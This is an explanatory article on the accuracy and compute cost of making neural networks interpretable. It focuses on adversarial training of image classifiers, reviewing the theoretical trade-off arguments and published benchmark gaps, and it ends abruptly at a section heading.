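# What it costs to make neural networks interpretable: adversarial training, regularisation and the trade-off with accuracy

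## What is traded, and how each side is measured

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability in machine learning as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. Neural networks do badly by this standard because each is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights, and it usually scores the network only on how well it does its task.

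Some researchers study a finished network with separate tools, while others change the training so that the network is easier to understand. A network trained this way often makes more mistakes or needs more computing power to perform equally well. The interpretability tax is the performance lost or extra computing power used to gain interpretability, relative to a comparable network trained without these changes.

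### Losses, penalties and hard constraints

Training needs a loss, a single number that is high when the network's answers are bad. Classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Language models use the same loss for predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The training algorithm computes how the loss would change with each weight, adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

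Regularisation adds a penalty or constraint that favours some solutions over others. With $\theta$ standing for all the weights, a penalty gives the general form

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \, R(\theta)$$

Here $R$ is a number that grows with some unwanted property, and the penalty strength $\lambda$ sets the weight of $R$ relative to the task loss. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training. When $\lambda$ is very large, training mostly shrinks $R$, and the network becomes over-regularised, meaning it no longer fits the structure its task needs. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) sets $R$ to the squared sensitivity of the loss to small changes in the input. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) subtracts $\alpha\mu_{SI}$ from the loss, where $\mu_{SI}$ measures how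 strongly neurons specialise in single classes, so a positive $\alpha$ rewards specialisation and a negative $\alpha$ discourages it.

A hard constraint rules out some networks altogether instead of penalising them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models. The fewer nonzero weights allowed, the stronger the constraint. A designer can also build a constraint into the architecture, the fixed plan of the network's parts. For example, a concept bottleneck is a layer that makes every prediction pass through human-labelled concepts, such as "whiskers" and "tail" for predicting "cat".

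### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. For images the change can be too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training means training on inputs altered in this way, and its original purpose was security. It belongs here because several groups noticed that the resulting networks also look easier to interpret. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a minimum over a maximum:

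$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change $\delta$ that most raises the loss on an input $x$ with correct label $y$. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$, as measured by a stated norm.

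Two norms are common, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels illustrates how they differ. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, so the image contains 3,072 numbers.

- Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single number. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move all 3,072 numbers at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.
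- Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With a budget of 0.5 the attacker can move one number by half its range and leave the others alone, or move all of them by about 0.009, a little over two brightness steps.

An epsilon is meaningless unless its norm is given. In this example, changing every input value by the full $\ell_\infty$ budget produces a change with an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget.

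Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so attack methods approximate it. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size $\epsilon$, moving each pixel value in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and brings the image back inside the budget after each one. Both methods add computation to every weight update.

Such networks have a clean accuracy, measured on unaltered test data, and a robust accuracy, measured on test data that an attacker has altered within the budget.

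### What people look at inside a network

An input gradient is the derivative of the loss, or of the output, with respect to the input. For an image, it has one value for each pixel value, so researchers can draw it as a map of which pixels matter. It describes the network only near that image, and for ordinary networks the map is often noisy.

Other methods look at activations, the numbers that a network's neurons produce for a given input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found the term hard to define. Their working definition is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing.

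Real networks often seem to have fewer neurons than features. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions is said to use superposition, and its features overlap and interfere. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy network given five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, and a feature at full strength registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. The network can tolerate this interference because rare features seldom occur together. However, superposition makes neurons harder for people to interpret, because a single neuron responds to several unrelated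 features.

A sparse autoencoder is one response to superposition. It is a second network, trained on a finished model's activations, that represents them as a few active features from a very long list and reconstructs the activations from those features. Training it does not change the model. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* that a direction the autoencoder returns may reflect the data or the autoencoder's design rather than anything the model uses in its computation.

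A circuit is the small part of a network that is enough to perform one task. Gao and colleagues define its nodes as single neurons and channels, and its edges as the nonzero weights between them. To find a circuit, they delete nodes by freezing each at its average activation, and search for the smallest set of remaining nodes that still reaches a target loss on the task. One task is to predict whether a string in Python code should close with a single or double quotation mark.

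### Measures of interpretability

The interpretability measure most closely tied to adversarial training is the quality of gradient maps. Looking at the maps is the simplest test, but it is unreliable because some older techniques produce sharp pictures by partly recovering the input image, regardless of the network's decision. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, therefore ranked pixels by their gradients and replaced between 10 and 90 per cent of them with a constant value. They then trained a fresh network on the altered images and recorded its accuracy. If the map is good, removing the top-ranked pixels should lower accuracy a lot, and removing the bottom-ranked ones should lower it only a little. The final score subtracts the result for a random ranking.

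For single neurons, Leavitt and Morcos use a class selectivity index:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the neuron's average activation for the class that excites it most, $\mu_{-max}$ is its average for all other classes, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero (it has nothing to do with the perturbation budget). The index runs from 0, for a neuron that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a neuron that responds to one class only. An average of 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else gives 0.8. A neuron that carries a little information about many classes scores low, however useful it may be.

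Gao and colleagues measure circuit size as the geometric mean of the number of edges over 20 small tasks. They treat a model with fewer edges as more interpretable, but call this only a proxy. They also worked through three circuits by hand, taking roughly a researcher-day for each, to check that the small circuits made sense.

Concept bottlenecks need another measure, because many recent versions add a sidechannel, an unlabelled path that carries extra information around the concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures how often the prediction stays the same when this path's content is replaced with something that does not depend on the input. The resulting Sidechannel Independence Score is 100 per cent when the named concepts alone determine every prediction.

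Interpretability can be measured by asking people for ratings. Ross and Doshi-Velez showed altered digits to 11 subjects and asked which labels a reasonable classifier might give, to learn whether a network's mistakes made sense to a person. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this kind of test human-grounded evaluation, in which real people do a simplified task. They rank it between application-grounded evaluation, such as doctors making real diagnoses with the system, and functionally-grounded evaluation, which uses a formal proxy without people. Gradient scores, selectivity, edge counts and sidechannel independence are all such proxies. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them, but much of the evidence on the interpretability tax uses proxies without that validation.

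These measures can't be converted into one another. They describe different objects (a map over pixels, a neuron, a wiring diagram, a set of predictions), and a network with few edges need not have clear gradient maps. Doshi-Velez and Kim raise this problem even within one family of proxies, asking how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes. A model can also do well on one measure and badly on another. Debot and Marra describe a model whose last step is a simple weighted sum that anyone can read, but whose only important input is an opaque sidechannel neuron that already encodes the answer. Among language models, Mack and colleagues found that their design led on two benchmark measures and trailed on a third. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark comparison of simpler models, calls objective measurement "notoriously ambiguous"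 and cites a set of criteria under which decision trees, a textbook example of a readable model, ranked low on interpretability.

### Units of cost and the matched baseline

Making image classifiers and concept models interpretable mostly reduces their test accuracy, measured in percentage points. A fall from 94 to 91 per cent is three points, but it raises the error rate by half, from 6 to 9 per cent. The same three-point fall therefore matters more on an easy task, where the error rate starts low, than on a hard one.

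For language models, the drop in performance is usually measured as an increase in loss. If the loss rises by 0.1, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next tokens falls by about a tenth. Small differences in loss are hard to picture, so researchers often convert them into a compute multiplier, which is how many times as much training compute the constrained model needs to reach the same loss as an unconstrained one. The multiplier includes both extra training tokens and extra time per token, so a model that needs seven times as many tokens and takes 1.2 times as long on each has a multiplier of about 8.4. Mack and colleagues estimate a multiplier of 8 to 14 for their models, and Gao and colleagues estimate 100 to 1,000 for theirs.

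The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) lists training cost, inference cost (the resources needed to run the finished model) and performance in separate columns, because a method can do well on one and badly on another.

All these figures depend on the matched baseline, an unconstrained network with the same architecture, data or loss as the constrained one. Which of these a study holds equal determines whether the constraint's effect appears as higher loss or as extra training compute. If the two networks have the same size and see the same data, the constrained one will usually end with a higher loss. If the researchers instead stop training the unconstrained network as soon as its loss equals that of the constrained one, the gap in loss disappears and the effect appears in the compute multiplier. Mack and colleagues chose their baselines this way,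 so their models match the dense (unconstrained) networks on standard tests of ability but took several times as much compute to train, a difference that the test scores alone don't show.

There is a good reason to compare networks at equal loss. If the constrained network is weaker than the one it is compared with, its circuits may be simpler merely because it does less, and researchers would wrongly attribute that simplicity to the constraint.

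### Cost curves and the operating region

The strength of each constraint is measured by $\lambda$, $\epsilon$, or the share of weights set to zero. A plot of performance against strength can take three shapes.

- **Costly from the first step.** Performance falls as soon as the constraint begins to bind. This happens when the constraint removes something that the network was using and cannot replace.
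- **Nearly free, then steep.** Performance stays level over some range and then drops. Many different settings of the weights can do a task about equally well, and a mild constraint merely selects among them.
- **Better before it worsens.** Performance first rises above the baseline, because the constraint keeps the network from fitting accidents of its training data, and falls later.

Simple calculus gives some reason to expect that the first gains in interpretability will require little loss of accuracy. At a minimum of the task loss, small changes to the weights affect that loss only to second order, while they can affect a smooth penalty to first order. Cutting a small $\lambda$ to a tenth therefore cuts the reduction in the penalty to about a tenth and the increase in task loss to about a hundredth. But the argument applies to training loss, not test accuracy, and doesn't establish how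 small $\lambda$ must be for it to hold.

Leavitt and Morcos found all three shapes in their experiments. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy even at small regularisation strengths. Reducing selectivity left accuracy unchanged over a wide range for one network and raised it for another, but by that measure both networks became less interpretable. A flat accuracy curve is therefore of little use unless the measure of interpretability rises over the same range.

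The operating region is the range of constraint strengths at which a named measure of interpretability rises and performance stays close to the matched baseline. If performance falls as soon as the constraint is applied, the region is empty unless the user accepts a stated loss. If performance holds steady and then drops steeply, the region begins where the interpretability measure starts to rise and ends where the steep drop begins. If performance improves first, the region can extend past the peak, to the point where performance has fallen back to the baseline or slightly below it. How close performance must stay to the baseline is a choice. Ross and Doshi-Velez kept only penalty strengths at which the network was at least 97 per cent as accurate as normal on unaltered validation images, then took the one that best resisted attack. For a network with 90 per cent accuracy, their rule allows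 a loss of 2.7 percentage points.

Barbiero (2026) claims in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that full expressive power and interpretability can coexist, and that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design. If so, a steep trade-off curve is evidence against the particular constraint tested, but a better constraint may still exist. No single failure could therefore refute the claim. The best support for it would be a constraint that raises an independent measure of interpretability on a demanding task without lowering accuracy.

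Even for one constraint, the trade-off curve can change with the amount of training data and the size of the model. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training images are few but lowers it when they are plentiful. Gao and colleagues plot their models by loss and circuit size to find the capability-interpretability frontier, the set of models for which neither quality can improve without the other getting worse. Zeroing more weights in a network of fixed size moves it along this frontier, towards smaller circuits and a higher loss. Making the network larger moves the frontier itself, so a constraint strength that raises the loss too much in a small model may be acceptable in a large one.

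## How much accuracy adversarial training costs image classifiers

Adversarial training lowers the clean accuracy of most image classifiers, and researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether this loss is avoidable. If it comes from shortcomings in current training methods, better methods could provide the side benefits of robust networks, such as clearer gradients, with little loss of accuracy, but no training method will remove a loss that comes from the images themselves.

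### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues argued that the loss may be inevitable. They invented a classification task simple enough to analyse exactly, in which each input has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

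The strong feature $x_1$ matches the label with probability $p$, for example 0.95. Each weak feature is a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred a small distance $\eta$ from zero on the same side as the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta$ is 0.03. The sign of any single weak feature matches the label about 51 per cent of the time. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the centre at 0.03 but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. The centre is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87 per cent of the time. A classifier that uses only this average is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature, which is right 95 per cent of the time.

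An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$, can move each weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label. This moves the centre of the average from 0.03 to −0.03, so its sign is right only 0.13 per cent of the time. Each shift is tiny compared with the spread of a single weak feature, but all 10,000 shifts point the same way, so averaging does not cancel them. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only that feature scores 95 per cent with or without the attack.

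Tsipras and colleagues then proved a limit that holds for every possible classifier on this task. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, robust accuracy against a budget of $2\eta$ or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19 × 0.01, or 19 per cent. At 96 per cent clean accuracy the limit rises to 76 per cent, and at 95 per cent it reaches 95 per cent, which the strong feature achieves alone.

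Counting cases shows where the limit comes from. In clean data the strong feature points to the wrong label in 5 per cent of cases, while the weak features still point to the right one. A classifier that makes errors on only 1 per cent of all inputs can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. The attacker reverses the weak features, so conflicts now make up 95 per cent of cases, and in all of them the strong feature is right. These inputs look exactly like the conflicts in clean data, so the classifier still follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them. A fifth of 95 per cent is 19 per cent. (Making the permitted errors on other inputs would raise robust accuracy by less.)

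More training data would not help, because the limit follows from the task itself. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that adversarial training gives the weak features of a standard linear classifier no weight, which leaves both clean and robust accuracy at $p$. They saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Classifiers trained the ordinary way used even pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarially trained ones did not use any pixel whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the attacker's budget.

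They also measured the loss of accuracy in deep networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with each network trained and attacked at the same budget.

| Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 92.20 | – | – |
| $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | 89.64 | 69.92 | 0.99 |
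| $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 86.54 | 57.79 | 0.08 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 79.57 | 41.93 | 0.00 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.08 | 91.77 | 84.70 | 45.60 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.31 | 88.38 | 68.69 | 8.80 |
| $\ell_2$, 1.25 | 75.75 | 39.76 | 3.30 |

The smallest $\ell_\infty$ budget lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points, and a budget of 8/255 lowered it by 12.6. The smallest $\ell_2$ budget lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points and raised robust accuracy from 46 to 85 per cent. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 left clean accuracy unchanged at about 99.3 per cent, and a budget of 0.3 lowered it to 97.4. Mixing ordinary images into the training did not remove the trade-off. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a half-and-half mixture recovered 5.2 points of clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points.

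### The loss across 186 published models

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy but leave out the clean accuracy of an ordinary network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks, and groups the models into four tracks by dataset and perturbation budget. Two tracks use CIFAR-10, one uses CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and one uses ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of larger photographs.

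The size of the gap depends on the ordinary network chosen for comparison, and Bunzel used several kinds of baseline:

- The best result, the median result and the median of the ten best results on Papers with Code, a website that collects published scores. Bunzel calculated each of these with and without models that had used extra training data.
- The best ordinary result published by the end of the robust model's own year.
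- The published accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture, or a similar one.

The table below gives averages for each track. The gaps are in percentage points, and a negative gap means the robust models are less accurate on clean images.

| Track | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
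| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) |

Gaps to the best ordinary model are large partly because the two models have different designs. Matching models by year barely changes the gaps, which are then 11.92, 7.70, 29.40 and 17.76 points, because the record on both CIFAR datasets dates from 2020 or earlier and the ImageNet record from 2022. The architecture-matched gaps come closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, and average between 3.5 and 17.5 points. On the larger CIFAR-10 track, a typical matched network has 96 per cent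 clean accuracy, so a loss of 7.59 points raises its error rate from 4 to nearly 12 per cent.

For 94 models, nobody had published a score for an ordinarily trained network with the exact architecture, so Bunzel used a related one, calling this a proxy match. Another 90 models had an exact match, and two had none. For example, Bunzel compared WideResNet-70-16, a design popular for robust training, with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has 95.34 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. (The numbers in these names give the network's depth and width.) An ordinarily trained WideResNet-70-16 might well do better, in which case the true loss of accuracy is larger than the table suggests.

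The CIFAR-100 proxies seem to contain an error in the opposite direction. The most robust model there has 75.13 per cent clean accuracy, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34 per cent, exactly the score of WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. The similar WideResNet-28-10 scores only 80.75 per cent on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The average of −13.96 points from the ten exact matches is therefore safer to use than −17.47, though ten models are a small sample.

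Even exact matches can understate the accuracy loss. About a quarter of the robust models on the larger CIFAR-10 track used extra training data, so some comparisons match the architecture but give the robust model more data. For ImageNet designs from a standard software library, Bunzel used scores from the library's original training recipe instead of its improved one, which favours the robust models. At least three robust models beat their matched baselines, but only by 0.17 to 0.40 points. The two on CIFAR-10 had proxy baselines, and the one on ImageNet had an exact match.

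Newer and stronger defences have not removed the gap. The next table compares the ten most robust models in each track with ordinary models that used no extra data.

| Track | Clean accuracy of the ten | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to median of ten best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 93.65 | −5.85 | −5.05 | −5.45 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 93.80 | −5.70 | −4.90 | −5.30 |
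| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 74.87 | −21.21 | −15.13 | −17.88 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 77.94 | −13.06 | −4.56 | −11.91 |

On all four tracks, the ten most robust models have higher clean accuracy than the average robust model. Robust and clean accuracy have therefore risen together across the field as researchers adopted larger networks, more data and better training methods. On ImageNet, robust models published in 2019 averaged 62.56 per cent clean accuracy, while those published in 2024 averaged 77.35 per cent. RobustBench's newest model is from 2024, so Bunzel's figures don't cover methods from the past two years.

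### Whether the loss is unavoidable

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies to photographs only if photographs resemble their invented task. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that they do not. They measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance between each image and the nearest image of a different class. In the CIFAR-10 training set the smallest distance was 0.212, while the usual attack budget is 0.031 (8/255). The smallest distance was also more than twice the usual budget on MNIST and on a simplified version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. The same was true of SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images.

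If classes lie this far apart, a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist, for example one that assigns each image to the nearest class. An attacker who changes a cat picture by 0.031 leaves it within 0.031 of the cat class and at least 0.18 from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. Yang and colleagues proved that such a classifier exists for any set of classes separated by at least twice the attacker's budget. The proof does not cover the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where the classes overlap because bell curves have no outer limit.

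However, distances between sampled images cannot establish that the underlying classes are separate. Suppose someone drew 10,000 points per class from the invented task described above, with 10,000 weak features. Even the closest pair from opposite classes would differ by more than 4 in some feature, while the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.06. The sample would easily pass the separation test, yet no classifier for that task can be both very accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution of images. A nearest-class classifier also requires every possible member of each class, which a finite training set cannot supply.

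Their training experiments are better evidence that the loss of accuracy is not inevitable. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 99.8 per cent of its training images correctly, and about 93 per cent of them even under attack. On new images, its accuracy was 83.5 per cent, compared with 93.8 per cent for an ordinary network, and fell to 43.5 per cent under attack. The adversarially trained network was therefore both accurate and robust on its training images, but this did not carry over to new ones.

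If poor generalisation causes the loss, standard remedies for it should help. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one. On SVHN, the best robust method's clean accuracy rose from 92.4 to 95.2 per cent, only 1.5 points below that of an ordinary network with dropout. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved less, and the best robust network with dropout remained 7.4 points behind.

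Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explained how adversarial training could reduce accuracy when there is too little data, even if a perfectly accurate and robust model exists. Suppose a linear model has two weights, A and B, with true values of 1 and 0, and the training data contain no information about either. A training method that picks the smallest weights that fit the data would set both to zero. If one altered but correctly labelled example is added, the only new information is that A and B sum to 1. The smallest weights that fit are then 0.5 each, which is closer to the true value of A but further from that of B.

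The effect on test error depends on how much the two inputs vary. If the input multiplied by A has a variance of 1 and the input multiplied by B has a variance of 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. The extra example was correct, but it increased the error because the data still did not fully determine A and B. An example that determined B would eliminate the error.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the number of labelled images grew. Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial training helped when images were few and hurt when they were plentiful. Both patterns can occur as a single training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that, for a weak attacker, the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero. For an attacker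 strong enough to change the correct answer, the gap remains even with unlimited data.

The dispute is therefore partly about whether changes within the usual perturbation budgets can alter an image's correct label. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that these small changes are meant to be invisible to people, so a person is already an accurate and robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, and that the networks may owe their last few points of accuracy to patterns that people ignore. A robust network would have to give up those points. There is also some evidence that changes within the usual budgets can fool people. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90 per cent as models and datasets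 grew, partly because some of the attacked images also fooled people.

### Attempts to reduce the loss

Many remedies adjust the balance between the two goals. TRADES, a widely used method from 2019, trains on clean images and adds a penalty for changing the prediction under attack. *SORA* (2026) gives its objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x) \,\|\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big) \Big]$$

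Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the classes, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much those probabilities change when the attacker alters the image. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to stable predictions. The usual setting on CIFAR-10 is 6. Yang and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ from 3 to 6 increased robust accuracy from 46.6 to 48.6 per cent and lowered clean accuracy from 85.6 to 84.5 per cent.

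If the accuracy loss comes from having too little data, adding images should reduce it, even if they have no labels. In robust self-training, an ordinary network learns from the labelled images and then labels a large unlabelled set. A second network trains adversarially on both sets. The ordinary network's labels keep the second network's predictions accurate where labelled images are scarce. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) found that this method mostly removed the accuracy loss in a toy problem. Raghunathan and colleagues then proved that it removes the loss completely for linear regression without noise.

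Raghunathan and colleagues added self-training on 500,000 unlabelled images to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy rose from 87.3 to 91.8 per cent, and robust accuracy from 45.8 to 58.5 per cent. An ordinary network reached 95.2 per cent clean accuracy without the unlabelled images and 96.4 per cent with them. At equal data, adversarial training therefore lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points without the extra images and by 4.6 points with them. Comparing the self-trained robust network with the ordinary network that lacked those images would understate the loss, at 3.4 points.

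Two methods from 2026 reduce the accuracy loss by different amounts. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied training images that even a very weak attack (0.8/255) could make the model misclassify. Changing the size of the perturbations applied to these images in training affected clean accuracy but had almost no effect on robust accuracy. The method therefore uses smaller perturbations for such images, and adds a penalty that makes predictions change smoothly between two altered versions of the same image.

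*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) instead varies the budget at random during training and sometimes sets it to zero. The table below compares both methods with the earlier ones, all using the WideResNet-28-10 architecture on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Ordinary network | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Raghunathan and colleagues) | 87.3 | 45.8 | 95.2 | 7.9 |
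| Robust self-training (Raghunathan and colleagues) | 91.8 | 58.5 | 96.4 | 4.6 |
| Smaller perturbations for some images (Wang and colleagues) | 87.5 | 51.8 | 96.0 | 8.5 |
| Varied budgets (*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*) | 94.2 | 48.3 | 96.0 | 1.8 |

The ordinary score of 96.0 per cent in the last two rows comes from Bunzel's baselines, so the accuracy losses in those rows are approximate. The robust scores were not all measured with the same attack, so they are not strictly comparable.

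Wang and colleagues present their method as harmonising accuracy and robustness, but their result tables include no ordinary network for comparison. In their own experiments, the method improved on plain adversarial training by 0.05 points of clean accuracy and 0.8 points of robust accuracy on this architecture, and by 0.8 and 1.2 points on the smaller ResNet-18. These gains over earlier robust networks are modest, and nearly all of the loss of accuracy remains. RPAT, a 2025 method they tested against, reached 82.3 per cent clean accuracy on a network similar in size to ResNet-18, for which Bunzel reports 93.0 per cent with ordinary training.

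Varying the budget appears to give much higher clean accuracy, but the comparison is fair only if the attack was as strong as AutoAttack and the same fixed network was tested at every budget. Even then, there is a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. When the researchers used unaltered images more often, clean accuracy rose from 94.2 to 94.6 per cent, while robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 48.3 to 46.6 per cent. The network with 94.2 per cent clean accuracy had 82.6 per cent robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255, so someone who needs only mild robustness would give up little accuracy.

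Yang and colleagues and Raghunathan and colleagues have good reason to reject the idea that the loss of accuracy is fixed. More data and better generalisation reduce the loss, which would be hard to explain if it came entirely from the images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses how much robust classifiers depend on the amount of training data. But no method here has removed the loss at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) still describes the trade-off as "hard to handle".

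The trade-off looks better at smaller perturbation budgets. Yang and colleagues tested a penalty that keeps the loss nearly linear around each image, using the simplified ImageNet and a budget of 0.005. The penalty raised robust accuracy from 8 to 53 per cent, while clean accuracy was 93.44 per cent, against 93.47 for the ordinary network. Full adversarial training reached 82 per cent robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 points.

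The effect on accuracy also depends on how the attacker can change the image. Raghunathan and colleagues tested an attacker who could only rotate and shift CIFAR-10 images. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised clean accuracy from 94.6 to 95.0 per cent, and self-training raised it to 95.8. A rotated or shifted photograph still looks natural, so learning to ignore the change also helps with ordinary test images.

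### Performance on new tasks

Clean accuracy on the original dataset can also understate how useful a robust network is. Developers often train a network on ImageNet and then adapt it to another task with fewer images, a practice called transfer learning. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compared robust and ordinary networks on 12 classification tasks, and on finding objects in images and tracing their outlines. The robust networks consistently matched or beat the ordinary ones, even though they had lower accuracy on ImageNet.

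This result fits the idea that robust training discards patterns that help on one dataset but are of little use elsewhere. The network is still less accurate on ImageNet, but a developer who adapts it to another dataset may lose no accuracy.

Robustness itself transfers less reliably. Zimmerli and colleagues adapted ImageNet networks using images partly covered by coloured geometric patterns. The networks then handled new pattern shapes better, but not new colour schemes.

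## Whether adversarially trained classifiers are easier to interpret

The input gradient of an ordinary image classifier usually looks like scattered noise. After adversarial training, the gradient of the same kind of network often traces the outline of the object in the picture, such as a dog. Tsipras and colleagues drew attention to this in 2018, and it is the main reason to think that adversarial training makes networks more interpretable, though less accurate. But Ross and Doshi-Velez judged by eye that the gradients of adversarially trained networks were only slightly more interpretable than those of ordinary networks, and much less interpretable than those of networks trained with a direct penalty on gradients.

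### Why robust gradients resemble objects

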